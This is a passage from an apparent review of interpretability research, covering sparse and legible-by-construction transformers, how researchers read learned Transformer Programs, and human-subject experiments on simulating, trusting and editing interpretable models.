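Another option is to limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active for each token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95 per cent of this probability. They respond to things such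 as a character's hunger and the words "something to".

The researchers compare this circuit to a readable program, but it explains only one prediction for one prompt. All 11 neurons are in feed-forward layers, so the circuit doesn't simplify the attention heads. For 14 of 15 further prompts, the researchers found circuits of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard. They found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's concern about switching nodes off applies to them too.

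### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may have other uses. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a simple description that holds across all kinds of training text. They set the weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

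Two checks score each function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's loss is 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight:

- **Recovery** restores the weight only where the function returns true. If the loss falls to 2.001, the function accounts for 90 per cent of the weight's effect.
- **Inverse** restores the weight only where the function returns false. If the loss falls only to 2.0095, those places account for just 5 per cent of the effect.

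The score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse. Here it is 0.90, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The function may return true on at most half of the text, because otherwise a function that always returns true would get a perfect score.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested nonzero feed-forward weights in Gao and colleagues' Python model, in a sparse model and a dense one that Drori trained with the same architecture, and in Pythia-70m, a standard dense language model. The table shows the percentage of weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

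| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Repeated testing affected the dense models most, eliminating nearly all their apparent successes. The abstract's range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models doesn't match any column of these results.

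Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of all parameters have explanations, but they count the zeros, which make up 98 to 99 per cent of the weights and need no explanation. Among the nonzero weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stays the same.

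Some failures may come from the restricted form of the descriptions, which can refer only to nearby tokens. For example, one weight helps determine whether a string is still open. The best function that could use only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

These functions are discrete and executable, but they are not an extracted program because they predict only where a weight matters. Even a perfect function for every weight would not be enough to run the model, since it would leave out what the weight contributes to the answer. The scores measure whether a description predicts a weight's effects, with no human readers involved, so a long list of unrelated tokens could score well without making sense to anyone.

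### Building a language model from named operations

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes the components of the model instead of searching for circuits afterwards. In the main version, each attention head computes two sets of numbers between 0 and 1, called operands, for every token. An operand A is meant to show how strongly some feature is present. The head then combines pairs of operands:

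A and B = A × B
A and not B = A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72. The head averages these results over the positions it attends to. The attention pattern and the output matrix remain ordinary. In an earlier design, Oskin tied each head's output directly to words in the vocabulary, but the heads then produced constants regardless of their input.

Some feed-forward units use the same two operations. Others are quantifiers, which Oskin introduced in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026). A quantifier estimates either whether a feature has occurred earlier in the text or the proportion of the earlier text in which it occurred, and learns how quickly to forget. However, half or three-quarters of the feed-forward units, depending on the version, remain ordinary neurons.

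Logic gate networks use the same formula for "and" during training, but Oskin's model keeps continuous values afterwards. A penalty of v(1 − v) pushes each operand v towards 0 or 1, but nothing rounds v, so there is no discrete model to convert to code.

### What "legible" means in these models

Oskin scores legibility automatically. A channel counts as "selective" if its value varies enough between tokens and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of them. When only the attention heads used the new design, 38 to 62 per cent of their value channels were selective, depending on the settings. The abstract gives the range as 44 to 62 per cent, which omits the least successful setting.

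A channel can pass this test without having an identifiable meaning. Oskin inspected the tokens that most strongly activated selective channels and found a clear theme in roughly half of the channels. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", while another, with no clear theme, responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

Combining the new attention heads with the new feed-forward units lowered the scores. Only 30 to 35 per cent of the attention channels were selective, nearly all of them in the deeper layers. In the most readable versions, 25 per cent of the feed-forward operands were selective when a quarter of the units used named operations, and 11 per cent when half did. The abstract describes the feed-forward units as "named set and quantifier operations throughout", where the names refer only to the operations. The architecture guarantees that a unit computes "A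 and not B" but doesn't determine what A and B stand for.

Oskin's main example shows the difference. The model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Two of the largest contributions come from a unit that favours superlatives such as "best" and "greatest" and a unit that favours negative words such as "not". The superlative unit computes "A and not B", but A and B both respond to determiners (words such as "the"). Oskin doesn't claim to know why subtracting one determiner signal from another favours superlatives.

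The labels "superlative" and "negation" come from checking which words each unit makes more likely. In the same analysis, the ordinary baseline model also had a superlative unit. The new architecture shows which operation each unit performs, but after training a person still has to work out what the unit means.

### Parity at 125 million parameters

Oskin reports that this readability does not measurably reduce quality. The comparison uses models with 125 million parameters and one training run each. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the baseline and the two most readable versions after one and two passes through the training data.

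| Model | LAMBADA, one pass | BLiMP, one pass | LAMBADA, two passes | BLiMP, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 25.4 | 80.7 | 27.5 | 82.3 |
| Quarter of units named | 24.7 | 80.6 | 26.4 | 80.9 |
| Half of units named | 26.1 | 79.8 | 26.2 | 79.3 |

After one pass the results are close, but after two the baseline leads on both tests. Its lead is clearer in perplexity on LAMBADA, which measures how uncertain a model is about the right word (lower is better). After one pass, perplexity was 109.4 for the baseline and 115.7 and 109.9 for the readable versions. After two, it was 78.1 for the baseline and 98.2 and 94.6 for the readable versions. Oskin treats this as parity because a single run of each model can't separate a real difference from chance. The results are equally compatible with the readable versions falling further behind as training continues, and only more runs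 could settle the question.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), Oskin identifies a flaw in the penalty that pushes operands towards 0 or 1. An operand that is always 0 incurs no penalty but carries no information. Adding a second penalty for operands that vary too little raised the share of selective units to 78 per cent for feed-forward operands and 50 per cent for attention channels, again with reported parity. Naming the units remained harder, and only about half of the feed-forward operands corresponded to a recognisable category of words.

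## What researchers find when they read the learned programs

The code extracted from a Transformer Program sets out every step up to the final classifier, but someone still has to explain it, and so far that has usually been one of the researchers who published the program. They know the task and choose which excerpts to print, and nobody records how many other excerpts made no sense to them. An expert reading can show that a particular piece of code has a clear explanation, which others can check against it, but not how much of the program is equally clear or whether anyone else could follow it. Lee and colleagues also state that they used generative AI to help analyse and interpret their results, so their explanations don't show what a person could work out unaided.

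### A sorting program built from heuristics

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program with two layers of four attention heads. It was more than 99 per cent accurate, and its code was about 300 lines long, excluding the classifier weights. Its inputs contain up to six symbols from 0 to 4. At positions 1 and 2, one first-layer head searches the input for a 1, and at positions 3 to 6 it searches for a 4. If it finds the symbol, the classifier raises that symbol's score at the position the head is searching from.

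The rule makes rough sense, since small numbers belong near the start of a sorted list and large ones near the end, but it isn't a method of sorting. The list 4, 2, 1, 3, 1, 0 should become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4. The head supports a 1 at the first two positions and a 4 at the other four, so it is right only at positions 2 and 6. If six random symbols include at least one 4, the sorted list has a 4 at position 3 only 2 per cent of the time, at position 4 13 per cent of the time, at position 5 47 per cent of the time and at position 6 every time. Yet the classifier gives a 4 from this head the same weight at all four positions, so other components must correct for this.

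Using a Python debugger, the researchers also found a pair of heads in two layers that carries a symbol from an early position to later ones, and another from a late position to earlier ones. They don't explain how this helps the program sort. They conclude that their programs contain "both brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

The learned sorting program is much longer than one a person would write. It has eight heads, and the best sorting model in Friedman and colleagues' main experiments has 24. The handwritten RASP program by Weiss and colleagues needs two layers with one head each, and it works for any length and any alphabet. It counts how many symbols belong before each one, then moves each symbol to the resulting position.

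This comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned programs, because the RASP solution tests whether one symbol is less than another, which a head in a Transformer Program can't do directly. A sorting program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand under the same restrictions has three layers, with one counting head per symbol in each layer, so it needs 15 heads for five symbols. The learned program's eight heads are not excessive by that standard, although the hand-written program is correct on every input in its range and the learned one may not be.

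Ordinary transformers also find solutions that their designers didn't expect. Weiss and colleagues wrote a sorting program that needs two layers, but transformers they trained to sort with only one layer averaged 99.0 per cent accuracy. The attention was spread fairly evenly over the input, and the researchers inferred that the network counts the copies of each symbol and uses the totals to work out what belongs at each position. This method is sound for a small alphabet but differs from the one in their program.

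### Brackets, names and questions

The clearest circuit that Friedman and colleagues describe comes from a program for strings with two types of bracket. At each position, the program must report whether the string so far is balanced, could still become balanced, or is already invalid. The circuit detects one kind of invalid string in three steps:

1. A first-layer head copies the previous bracket.
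2. A lookup table reads the current and previous brackets and outputs 13 if together they form "(}" or "{)".
3. A second-layer head searches for a 13 and passes it on to later positions, because an invalid string can't become valid again.

Every step has an obvious purpose, but the circuit detects only mismatches between neighbours. In "({}}", the last bracket is of the wrong type, but no two neighbouring brackets form either of the forbidden pairs. The second-layer head also searches for a 13 at 15 of the 16 positions, but for a 4 at position 3. Other parts of the 733-line program have to handle these cases.

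A program must both detect a mismatch and pass that result on to later positions. A different program that Lee and colleagues trained for the same task correctly output "invalid" at a wrong closing bracket, but at the next position it classified the string as one that could still become balanced.

To find out how the program that recognises names in news reports distinguishes places from organisations, Friedman and colleagues ranked the classifier's inputs by the difference between their weights for the two labels. Many of the top inputs describe the word itself. Another comes from a head that copies one of the previous word's four variables, and one value of this variable favours a place. The researchers explain that a preposition such as "at" or "In" before a name makes a place more likely. But "Saturday" and "match" have the same value, so this head treats them exactly like "at". The preposition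 rule is a reasonable summary, but the code actually uses a list of words that only partly fits it.

They found something similar in a program that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. In a question beginning "how many people", the word "world" by itself suggests that the answer is a place. A head that copies a variable from an early position, usually the first or fourth, raises the score for a number instead. The words "how", "when", "year" and "date" all share the value it copies, but so do "are", "for" and "there".

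### A correct count and a wrong answer

Lee and colleagues used the code to explain individual mistakes. Their main example is a program for frequency ranking, which must list the distinct symbols in its input from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returns 4, 4, 1.

The mistake is at the second output position. There, one attention head counts the 4s in the input and correctly finds four. The table separates this count's contribution to the classifier's scores from all the others:

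| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, answer 3 leads answer 4 by about 0.1 points. The count's weights are about −2.15 for answer 3 and −0.36 for answer 4, so a count of four lowers answer 3's score by about 7.1 points more than answer 4's, and answer 4 wins.

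The same head supplies a count of four at the first output position, and the classifier uses the same weights at every position. The count therefore favours 4 over 3 by 7.1 points there too, where 4 is the right answer. At the second position, 4 has already appeared, so the other components need to favour 3 by more than 7.1 points, but they favour it by only 0.1. The count is correct at both positions, but a count of 4s can't indicate which place in the ranking the program is filling.

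This explains the arithmetic but only part of the failure. Answer 1 scored 10.887, so the right answer came third. If the program had only ruled out a second 4, it would have answered 1, which is also wrong. "Everything else" also combines more than 90 contributions, and any of them that favours 4 by more than about 7 points would be as much a cause of the error as the count. Lee and colleagues also point out that subtracting a contribution from the score doesn't remove the count from later components that use it. The table therefore doesn't show what the program would answer without this head.

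A larger model, retrained on more data that included more ties, returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input. At the second position it correctly counted two 3s, but the count again lowered the score for 3. The final scores were 13.771 for answer 1, 13.766 for answer 4 and 9.036 for answer 3, so the right answer, 3, was third again.

In this attempted repair, Lee and colleagues added ties because an earlier analysis of wrong answers had pointed to them, and they traced the code only afterwards. In the histogram failure, by contrast, reading the code showed that the answer seven was missing, which suggested what data to add.

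### Understanding a part and understanding the whole

Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm of either ranking program. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, including blank lines and comments but not the file of classifier weights, and each has 96 learned components. A count may affect the answer directly and also enter a lookup table that combines it with another value. Different inputs also follow different branches. The researchers conclude that understanding the whole requires "more than reading each component separately".

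A correct program can be just as hard to read. One of their retrained histogram models answers every possible input correctly. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, it must answer seven, and its scores at the first position are:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of the seven counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
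| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The first row makes sense only in combination with the others. On its own it looks like a mistake, because a count of seven lowers the score for the answer seven. With six copies of the symbol, the count would be 6 and the sum 36, and answer 6 would win by about eight points if everything else stayed the same. The program distinguishes six from seven by balancing the count against its square, which can't be seen from any single component.

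A reader understands a program locally when they know what one component does or why the program gave a particular answer, and globally when they can predict what it will do on inputs nobody has traced. The readings of the bracket, entity and ranking programs are local. A reader can understand the whole of a very short program, such as the three lines Huang and colleagues recovered for finding the most frequent character, but nobody has published a comparable account of a learned program with hundreds of lines.

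An explanation deserves more confidence if it correctly predicts new behaviour. Gao and colleagues' account of how a sparse language model counts brackets correctly predicted mistakes on long lists. The ranking traces, by contrast, explain mistakes the researchers had already found.

### What line counts measure

Code length is the only measure of readability that researchers have reported for a wide range of Transformer Programs. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat the shorter code of their Adaptive Transformer Programs as evidence that the programs are easier to understand. The table shows line counts from their paper and the original Transformer Programs paper.

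| Task | Original paper | Rerun of original | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 713 | 859 | 779 |
| Histogram | 160 | 199 | 189 |
| Double histogram | 423 | 586 | 513 |
| Sorting | 635 | 945 | 895 |
| Frequency ranking | 666 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Dyck 1 | 892 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Dyck 2 | 733 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

The adaptive programs are shorter than those from the rerun on every task but longer than those in the original paper. The two papers measure length differently, though. Friedman and colleagues counted lines of formatted Python, including basic library functions. Lai-Dang and colleagues counted the branches and return statements in each matching rule, the calls to attention functions, and the operations that compute scores. Their definition doesn't mention the lookup tables, which can be among the hardest parts to interpret.

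Shorter code isn't necessarily clearer, even when the counting method is the same. Lai-Dang and colleagues print a head from each version of the double-histogram program. The original has seven branches, which send position 0 to position 7, position 1 to position 2, position 2 to position 3, position 3 to position 5, and so on. The adaptive one has four. It sends positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 to position 6. Neither rule has an evident purpose. In a second example, the adaptive head has three branches instead of six, but they depend on another head's output instead of on position, so a reader must understand that head first.

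Code can also become shorter because the program has become worse. On frequency ranking, the switch to Sparsemax alone cut the code from 1,334 lines to 920 but lowered accuracy by almost three points. The best result was on question classification, where the code shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. On news topics, the code shrank by just 5 per cent. Lai-Dang and colleagues acknowledge that length can vary considerably between training runs on the same task, but they report only one count per task. They also acknowledge that the programs' complexity can make them hard for people to understand, and they did not test how well readers understood them.

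A very large difference in length is still informative, because almost any programmer can read ten branches but nobody can keep 5,000 in mind. For programs of several hundred lines, what the variables mean and how far a reader must trace them probably matter more than a 10 or 20 per cent reduction in length.

### What a debugger adds

In a conference talk, Friedman and colleagues conceded that "computer code can still be difficult to understand" and recommended standard tools for analysing it. A reader can use a debugger to pause the program at any line, inspect the variables and step through an example.

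Researchers can also pause an ordinary transformer and record every activation just as exactly. They can even produce a score table like the one for frequency ranking, because the model's final vector is a sum of its components' outputs. Once they know the scale applied by the last normalisation step, they can calculate how much each component added to an answer's score.

The code's main advantage is in the steps before the classifier. A debugger displays a count of four or a copied bracket, whereas an activation is a list of numbers that researchers first have to interpret. This advantage is smaller for arbitrary labels, such as the 13 in the bracket program, which readers can't interpret until they find the lookup table that produced it.

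The code also covers cases that didn't occur in the example. Someone who pauses the sorting program at position 2 can see that the head found a 1, and can read in the next branch that at position 3 it would have searched for a 4. A record of activations contains only what happened on the inputs the researchers ran, so they would need to run more inputs or analyze the weights to discover the second rule.

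Because each head reads named variables, a reader can trace how information flows without running the program. Friedman and colleagues traced it in programs with three layers and eight heads per layer, one for each algorithmic task. In the first layer, 83 per cent of the categorical heads copied an input token. In the third, 75 per cent copied the output of an earlier attention head or feed-forward block, so a reader has to trace the value back through the earlier layers to understand it. The debugger makes each step of this search exact, but neither Friedman and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured whether it helps people find errors faster than studying activations does.

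## Experiments in which people predict, use or edit the models

Most published readings of Transformer Programs come from researchers who knew in advance what each program was for. To find out what other people can learn from the code, researchers would have to give it to them and score what they can do with it. Experiments on simpler readable models, such as decision trees, rules and short scripts, have asked people to predict the model's output (forward simulation), predict the output after a given change to the input (a form of counterfactual simulation), notice when the model is wrong, and edit the model to make it work better.

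People who succeed at one task may fail at another. Someone can follow every step of a bad rule without noticing that it is bad, or improve a program without understanding most of it.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

A participant can do well on a simulation test without learning anything from the explanation. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, people who ignore the explanation and solve the task correctly will predict 90 per cent of its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests that prevent this. They studied two neural networks, one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

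The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the right answers and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from stage 2 again.

The improvement between stages 2 and 4 measures what the explanations added. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants who always gave the correct answer instead of predicting the model's would score only 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half of the input changes altered the model's prediction.

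Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions and compared five kinds of explanation. Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the model's prediction, raised participants' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of 70.7 per cent. Showing participants a similar example that the model had learned raised their accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from an average of 63.1 per cent. This evidence is modest because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance alone. The margins of error were also wide, so some of the other explanations may have helped.

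Seeing the same examples twice could also improve people's predictions. A control group that repeated the test without explanations would have measured this effect.

Anchor, one of the five methods, produces rules that each cover only inputs similar to the one being explained. For one film review, the rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the prediction positive. The counterfactual test replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for predicting the new output. An extracted program avoids this problem because it specifies an output for every input in its range, but this helps only readers who can follow the program.

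### Working out a model's answer by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can carry out a model's calculations themselves. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and a very small neural network. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two to five numerical inputs, so background knowledge could not help participants.

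The tree appeared as a diagram, and worksheets guided participants through the arithmetic of the other two models. Participants worked out a model's answer for one input, then had to give its answer after one number in that input changed slightly. For this second question they could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet to fill in. Every answer was yes or no. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered correctly.

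| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| Logistic regression | 63.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 59.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Participants beat chance on every question except the one about the neural network's changed input. But scores just above 50 per cent imply that few people worked out the answer. If everyone who didn't work it out guessed at random, only about 54 per cent of participants worked out the first answer for the tree, 27 per cent for the regression and 20 per cent for the network.

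Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. In their example tree, an answer five levels down takes 17 operations, and one ten levels down takes 32. Participants took longer as the number of operations grew. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy also fell, but the fall was clear only for decision trees. The other two models showed no clear trend, possibly because their operation counts varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations, but no tree or regression was that large, so they may have failed because of the type of model rather than its size.

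A Transformer Program combines the branches of a decision tree with the weighted sum of a logistic regression. Lee and colleagues' programs for frequency ranking have 96 learned components, and computing the score for just one answer takes nearly 100 additions. Very few people could work out such a program's answer by hand, even if they understood its parts well. In practice a developer would run the code, so hand calculation matters less than predicting what the program will do on inputs nobody has run.

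### Which rules take longer to read

Sets of rules with the same number of lines can differ in how much work they take to read. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) varied three features of if-then rules: their size, how often the same conditions recurred, and the use of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that may appear in several rules. For example, if several rules mention "cold and raining", the researchers could repeat those words each time or define them once as "bad weather" and use that name.

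According to Slack and colleagues' summary of this work, 900 people took part in six experiments. They predicted outputs, checked proposed answers and considered changes to the inputs. They took longer with more complex rules, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. Participants seem to have made up for the added complexity by taking more time, which a test that scores only accuracy would not measure.

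*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that people took longer when a rule used a newly defined name than when it repeated the description, even though repetition gave them more lines to read. The researchers had expected the names to save time, but looking up or remembering a new name evidently slowed people down.

These results may understate the difficulty for readers who are new to such rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier series of six experiments, recruited 100 people for each, with some experiments about recipes and others about medical treatment. It excluded people who got too many practice questions wrong, which left 77 and 73 participants in the two experiments on new chunks, so its results describe people who had already shown that they could use the rules.

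Each attention head and lookup table in a Transformer Program creates a new named variable for later components to read, so almost everything in the program depends on these variables. Replacing every variable with its definition would make all but the smallest programs far too long. Readers therefore have to look up the names, and a program's line count doesn't measure that work.

### Preferring a rule and understanding it

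Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish two properties that are often both called "interpretability". A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They tested plausibility in five online experiments, in which 390 people made 2,958 judgments.

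In the first experiment, participants saw a shorter and a longer rule with the same conclusion and chose the more plausible one. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The two rules in a pair usually had similar accuracy and covered similar numbers of cases. A positive correlation in the table means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

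| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Participants showed a statistically significant preference for longer rules on two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and no significant preference on the other two.

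Some participants may have misread the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, whereas a rule with two conditions covers only cases that meet both. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions to screen out people who misread "and". The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The added questions also raised the failure rate on the entry quiz from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may have been more careful in other ways.

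In another experiment, participants saw how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. They tended to prefer the rule with the higher success rate (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of cases made no significant difference (−0.08). In one pair, one rule was right for 53 per cent of 55 films and the other for 52 per cent of 995. The second figure is much more reliable because it is based on more films, but participants generally gave no weight to this.

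These results undermine the assumption that people will find a model more convincing if it is shorter. They don't conflict with the finding that complex rules take longer to use, because nobody in these experiments had to apply a rule. The rules had only a few conditions, so a preference for four conditions over one is weak evidence about programs with hundreds of lines.

Familiarity with the subject may also affect which models people find easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students rated larger models as easier to understand on a subject they were expected to know well, and smaller ones as easier on an unfamiliar subject. In another study, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short.

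People's ratings of an explanation are also a poor guide to how much it helps them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Participants gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four explanations, which did not clearly improve their predictions. Asking programmers whether an extracted program seems clear would therefore not show whether they understand it.

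### Noticing the model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), researchers varied the number of features a model used and whether participants could see its calculations. The researchers measured how well participants predicted the model's output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they noticed its errors. Participants were best at predicting models that used few features and showed their calculations, but seeing the calculations did not help them catch the model's mistakes.

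People can notice a model's mistake only if they have some independent idea of the right answer. Following the model's steps doesn't give them one, and may distract them from considering whether the answer makes sense.

Researchers have explained errors by reading Transformer Programs, but this does not show that readers can detect errors from the code alone. When Lee and colleagues read their histogram program, they already had an input that it got wrong. A test of error detection would give readers the code without that input and record whether they noticed that the answer seven was missing. It would also need to include correct programs, because otherwise readers who suspect every program would appear to be good at finding errors.

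### When a learned program makes people worse at a task

Explanations can also teach people to do a task themselves. Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tested this with logic programs, sets of rules that a computer had learned from examples. People who saw the rules for a simple classification task became better at classifying new cases. The researchers also recorded how long people took to inspect a rule and whether they could give it a meaningful name.

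Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then looked for cases in which such rules do harm. They defined the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying the examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone.

A negative result means that people would have done better without the explanation.

Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses so that participants couldn't rely on experience. In their Island Game, players take turns to claim nine territories. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. These combinations match the winning lines in noughts and crosses.

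Participants first chose the move they thought best in each of 15 positions. They then trained on nine questions that offered a choice of two moves, and learned the correct answer to each. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from a learned program. Finally, everyone faced rotated or reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

The program has separate rules for positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves. A "pair" is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can't win at once and can block only one of your pairs, so you win on your next turn. The rule for winning in three moves is longer and requires a move that creates exactly one pair, followed by a position in which the two-move rule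 applies.

Ai and colleagues use the term "cognitive window" for two conditions that an explanation can meet. Compared with people who learned alone, people given explanations did significantly better when the explanations met these conditions and significantly worse when they didn't.

The first condition limits how many possible programs a learner has to consider. If a program has n clauses, and there are p predicates and m templates for clauses with at most j conditions each, the number of possible programs is

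mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

With four templates, three predicates and two conditions per clause, each extra clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 3³ = 108. The researchers expect an explanation to do harm when the number of possibilities exceeds what the group can handle.

The second condition is that applying the rule takes less mental work than solving the problem from basic knowledge. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person would have to process. A board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself, and finding a single legal move takes 34. Counting pairs is a shortcut because the player doesn't have to imagine every possible reply. For positions that need only one winning move, the learned rule doesn't reduce the work, so the researchers predicted no benefit.

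The window is hard to apply to a new program because the first limit depends on how many clauses a particular group can understand, which researchers can find out only by testing that group. Participants also saw sentences and pictures rather than the logic program itself, so how the researchers presented the rules may have contributed to the harm.

Still, the result suggests that a readable program can leave people worse off than no explanation, as a set of rules did for some people even in a game with nine squares. Programs for frequency ranking are far longer and offer few shortcuts, so a person who tried to learn the task from one might do worse than someone who studied examples.

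The order in which people learn the parts of a program also matters. In a follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), researchers taught concepts in order of increasing complexity, which improved comprehension and led people to rediscover the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. When people also saw machine-learned explanations, they adapted their strategies and performed better. A Transformer Program's code lists variables in the order the network computes them, which may not be the best order for a reader.

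### Predicting the steps as well as the answer

A person may predict a model's answers correctly while misunderstanding how it works. In *Summarization Programs*, Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people to predict the model's steps. Their system summarises a news article by first generating a short program that specifies which sentences to compress, paraphrase or fuse. Neural networks then carry out these operations, so a reader can see the program but not how each operation produces its wording.

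Three of the authors served as participants. They received 31 articles with the system's summaries and wrote the program they thought had produced each summary. After studying the system's real programs for ten other articles, they tried the same 31 again. The researchers ran the participants' programs and compared the results with the system's summaries. The average ROUGE-2 score, which measures shared word pairs, rose from 62.8 to 66.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores rose for 61 per cent of the articles and fell for 10 per cent.

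The participants already knew how the system worked, which may explain their high initial score. They also attempted every article twice, and no control group repeated the task without seeing the programs, so some of the four-point gain may be due to practice. The score doesn't directly measure whether they found the right steps. Saha and colleagues point out that compressing a sentence and then paraphrasing it may give much the same result as paraphrasing it first.

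Even a correct plan would leave part of the behaviour unexplained, because the program doesn't show whether a fusion step will introduce an error. In a separate check of 107 operations, two experts judged that the fusion step combined its two sentences in 80 per cent of cases. About 20 per cent of its outputs contained claims that the original sentences did not support.

### Editing learned programs

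*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to repairing an extracted program. Its system, LEAPS, writes programs that move a simulated robot around a grid. LEAPS trains a neural network to translate lists of numbers into programs, then searches for the list whose program earns the highest reward. The finished program controls the robot directly, so there is no separate model for it to match.

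The researchers asked three people to improve three imperfect programs. The participants had programming experience but didn't know the programming language or the tasks. They had half an hour per program and could change at most five statements, then tried again with at most three. After each change, the interface showed the robot's movements and the new score. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the maximum.

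| Task | Original program | Up to three edits | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

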